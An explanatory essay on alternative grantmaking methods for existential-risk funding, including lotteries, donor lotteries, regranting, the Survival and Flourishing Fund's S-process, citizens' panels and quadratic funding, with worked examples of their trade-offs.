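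This lottery method would be risky in a field with few good ideas, because even a brilliant outline had a 91% chance of being eliminated. Only about a quarter of the applicants surveyed thought the method would lead to better projects than ordinary review.

### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery also uses a draw, but to choose who decides where the money goes. Contributors pool their money, and the winner directs all of it. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so on average they still direct $5,000.

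Pooling donations in a lottery saves donors a lot of research time. If 20 people each gave $5,000 separately and spent 20 hours choosing a charity, they would spend 400 hours in total. In a lottery, the winner could spend 100 hours and investigate far more thoroughly than any of them would have alone. The winner might visit a small group that no $5,000 donor would have had time to assess.

A donor lottery doesn't shift power from large donors to small ones, because each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. If Coefficient Giving put in 72% of a pool, it would have a 72% chance of directing the whole sum. A lottery may also make grantees' income less predictable. A group that could have relied on $5,000 from one contributor this year would instead have a 5% chance of $100,000.

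### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals budgets and lets them make grants on their own judgement. The case for it is that people working in a field hear about good projects before a foundation does. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, similarly advises donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) to use their local knowledge, because large funders have probably already funded the good projects that are easy to recognise.

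The FTX Future Fund gave grantmaking budgets to people outside its staff, known as regrantors. This spread decisions among more people, but all the budgets depended on the same companies, and the regrantors all lost them when FTX collapsed. Manifund does something similar on a much smaller scale. Donors can give directly to a project or to a regrantor they trust, who then decides independently what to fund. In the first ten months of 2026, the platform moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects across all its programmes, with roughly two full-time staff. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, runs a $500,000 fund on the platform and aims to make decisions within about a week.

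Regranting helps unusual projects because an applicant needs to persuade only one person. If each of 20 regrantors independently has a 5% chance of backing an odd but valuable project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. A dangerous project has the same 64% chance of being funded if each regrantor independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a safe one and backing it. Philosophers at FHI called this problem the unilateralist's curse. A funder can reduce the danger by letting staff block a grant for safety reasons alone, though someone then has to decide what counts as a safety reason.

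### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate form of delegation, the S-process. Each recommender states how much value they see in giving a group its first dollars, its next dollars and so on, and an algorithm divides the money based on these statements. In a simplified version, two invented recommenders, Anna and Ben, each have $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The table gives the value they see in each successive step.

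| Group | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, then 6, then 2 | 8, then 3, then 1 |
| B | 5, then 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 7, then 5 |

The algorithm alternates between Anna and Ben, each time giving $100,000 to the group where that person thinks it would add the most value, given what the group already has. If Anna starts, her first $100,000 goes to A. Ben now values another $100,000 for A at only 3, so his goes to C. The second round goes the same way, leaving A and C with $200,000 each. A committee that needed both members to agree would have given nothing to C, since Anna considers it worthless.

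If Ben starts instead, A gets $200,000 and B and C get $100,000 each. Smaller steps reduce the effect of going first. But recommenders may still leave popular groups for someone else to fund, hoping to save their own budget for other groups.

Zvi's account of being a recommender suggests that recommenders consider what the others will fund. In 2025 he gave low priority to training programmes and to groups that support other groups, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. If every recommender had reasoned this way, both would have received little, however much the recommenders valued them.

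He also lacked the time to examine every promising application seriously, despite working well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025, and wrote that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". Someone short of time is likely to trust familiar names, so a panel of outsiders may favour well-connected applicants just as a foundation's staff do. Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar process, charges donors fees of up to 5% and gives evaluators 2% of the money granted. On its expected first round of $45 million, that would be up to $60,000 each for 15 evaluators. The pay could lead evaluators to work more carefully. However, Zvi is also one of the 15, so the two panels are not entirely independent.

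The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes faster awards, called Speculation Grants, through around 40 people who each have a budget of $400,000–500,000. Together they can give away about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next S-process round. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, so in practice an applicant usually needs the support of one of these 40 people to be considered.

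### Participatory grantmaking and citizens' panels

All these methods leave the decisions to donors, experts or people whom donors trust. In participatory grantmaking, the intended beneficiaries instead choose the projects themselves or share the decision with the funder's staff. For example, tenants might allocate a housing charity's grants because they know which repairs are urgent.

A citizens' panel is more suitable when a decision affects everyone. The organisers select people at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear evidence from experts who disagree, discuss it and vote. Larger panels are more likely to include people with unusual opinions. If 5% of the public holds a certain view, the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is 54% for a panel of 12 and under 1% for a panel of 100.

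Cremer and Kemp proposed democratic procedures of this kind for existential-risk research in the paper that senior colleagues had tried to talk them out of publishing. They called for assemblies where citizens from around the world would discuss the futures they prefer, along with surveys and a more varied group of researchers. They also wanted citizens' assemblies to consider the field's policy recommendations before a wider public approved them, but they did not propose that citizens vote on grants.

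They gave two practical reasons besides fairness. Citizens would be unlikely to accept extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people to slightly improve the odds of a distant utopia. And a diverse group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of individually better problem-solvers, according to Lu Hong and Scott Page. But everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on what counts as a better solution, so diversity may not help in the same way when people disagree about what kind of future is worth protecting.

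### Letting many people decide with small sums

The Effective Altruism Forum's donation election is a small example of group grantmaking. In 2025, 314 people ranked charities and 44 people donated, so at least 270 voters were allocating only other people's money. The Animal Welfare Fund received $6,694, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation received $4,260 each. None of the three winners works on existential risk, which suggests that members of the movement might divide its money very differently than its largest donors do. But the voters were self-selected, and they may have passed over causes they thought already had enough money.

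Quadratic funding lets people vote with their own donations, while a matching fund gives extra weight to projects with many supporters. Vitalik Buterin, who gave the Future of Life Institute its Shiba Inu coins, developed it with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. A project with contributions c₁, c₂ and so on receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 yield (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which the matching fund pays $9,900. One gift of $100 yields (√100)² = $100, so the fund adds nothing. A project with many small donors therefore gets far more than one that raises the same amount from a single donor.

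Under this rule, a person can gain by pretending to be several people. A gift of T dollars, split equally between n accounts, yields n × T, so a person with $100 and 200 fake accounts could claim $20,000. Matching funds are limited, so the cheat also takes money from honest projects. If the fund has only $9,900 and scales down every match in proportion, the project with a hundred real supporters gets a match of $3,289 instead of $9,900, and the cheat gets $6,611.

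Identity checks can stop fake accounts but not collusion. Ten researchers could each give $10 to a friend's project and turn $100 into $1,000, then do the same for the next friend. In a field as small as existential-risk research, this would be hard to distinguish from sincere support among colleagues who admire one another's work. Identity checks also require donors to identify themselves, at least to the organisers, which could deter people who want to support a controversial critic.

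### Technical and dangerous proposals

A funder could let a panel of randomly chosen citizens divide its budget between risks and let specialists choose the projects. The citizens could judge whether to spend more on pandemics and less on AI, since that depends partly on values, but they could not easily judge whether a new method for detecting deception in AI systems is likely to work. Specialists would still have a lot of influence, because the panel would rely on them to explain how likely each risk is.

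Lotteries also need experts, since someone has to set the quality threshold. If all the reviewers consider an approach worthless, proposals that use it will never reach the draw. A funder could admit any proposal that one reviewer strongly supports, but that would also let in more bad projects.

Some proposals also contain information that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a way to make a virus spread more easily. If each person who reads such a proposal has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 2% with two programme officers and 63% with a citizens' panel of 100. Manifund's platform is unsuitable for these proposals because everything on it is public. Quadratic funding has the same problem, as donors need to know what they are supporting. A lottery could work if a few cleared reviewers removed dangerous proposals before the draw, but applicants would have to trust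 them not to use secrecy to exclude unpopular ones.

### People who cannot vote

Participatory grantmaking is hard to apply to human extinction because the affected public includes everyone. A random sample of 100 people from the world's population would include, on average, about 18 from India, 17 from China, four from the United States and one from Britain. Existential-risk research is concentrated in the United States and Britain. A panel of Californians or Londoners would be easier to organise but would have little claim to speak for the rest of the world.

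Future people cannot take part in these panels. Cremer and Kemp argue that voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them, so living people's self-interest also protects their descendants. This argument is good for a pandemic next year but weaker for a danger two centuries away. A panel could appoint some members to argue for future generations, but whoever chose those members would also be choosing between rival ideas of what future people would want. Donors who claim to act for future people are also unelected and face the same difficulty.

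### What the donor still controls

A donor who delegates grant decisions can still choose who makes them. Suppose Jaan Tallinn invited back only the recommenders whose choices he liked. After several rounds, the panel would probably agree with him much more often, even if he never overruled anyone. The same selection effect could shape a list of regrantors, the reviewers who set a lottery's threshold or the projects eligible for quadratic funding.

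Donors can also decide how much each group of delegates may spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its 2026 Freedom Track, one of three panels in its main round, to distribute $2–4 million. According to Manifund, the track ended up with $31.2 million, almost half of the round, so little of the recommenders' influence was settled in advance.

Donors have less control over money that a grantee has already received. In October 2026, the fund withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. It could hold back the rest of the grant, but it had already paid him an earlier Speculation Grant.

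Donors could give up more power by transferring several years' money to a separate charity and letting it draw new recommenders by lot from a list of qualified people. They could not then stop a panel that spent the money badly, so most would probably want to see a panel's work for a few years first.
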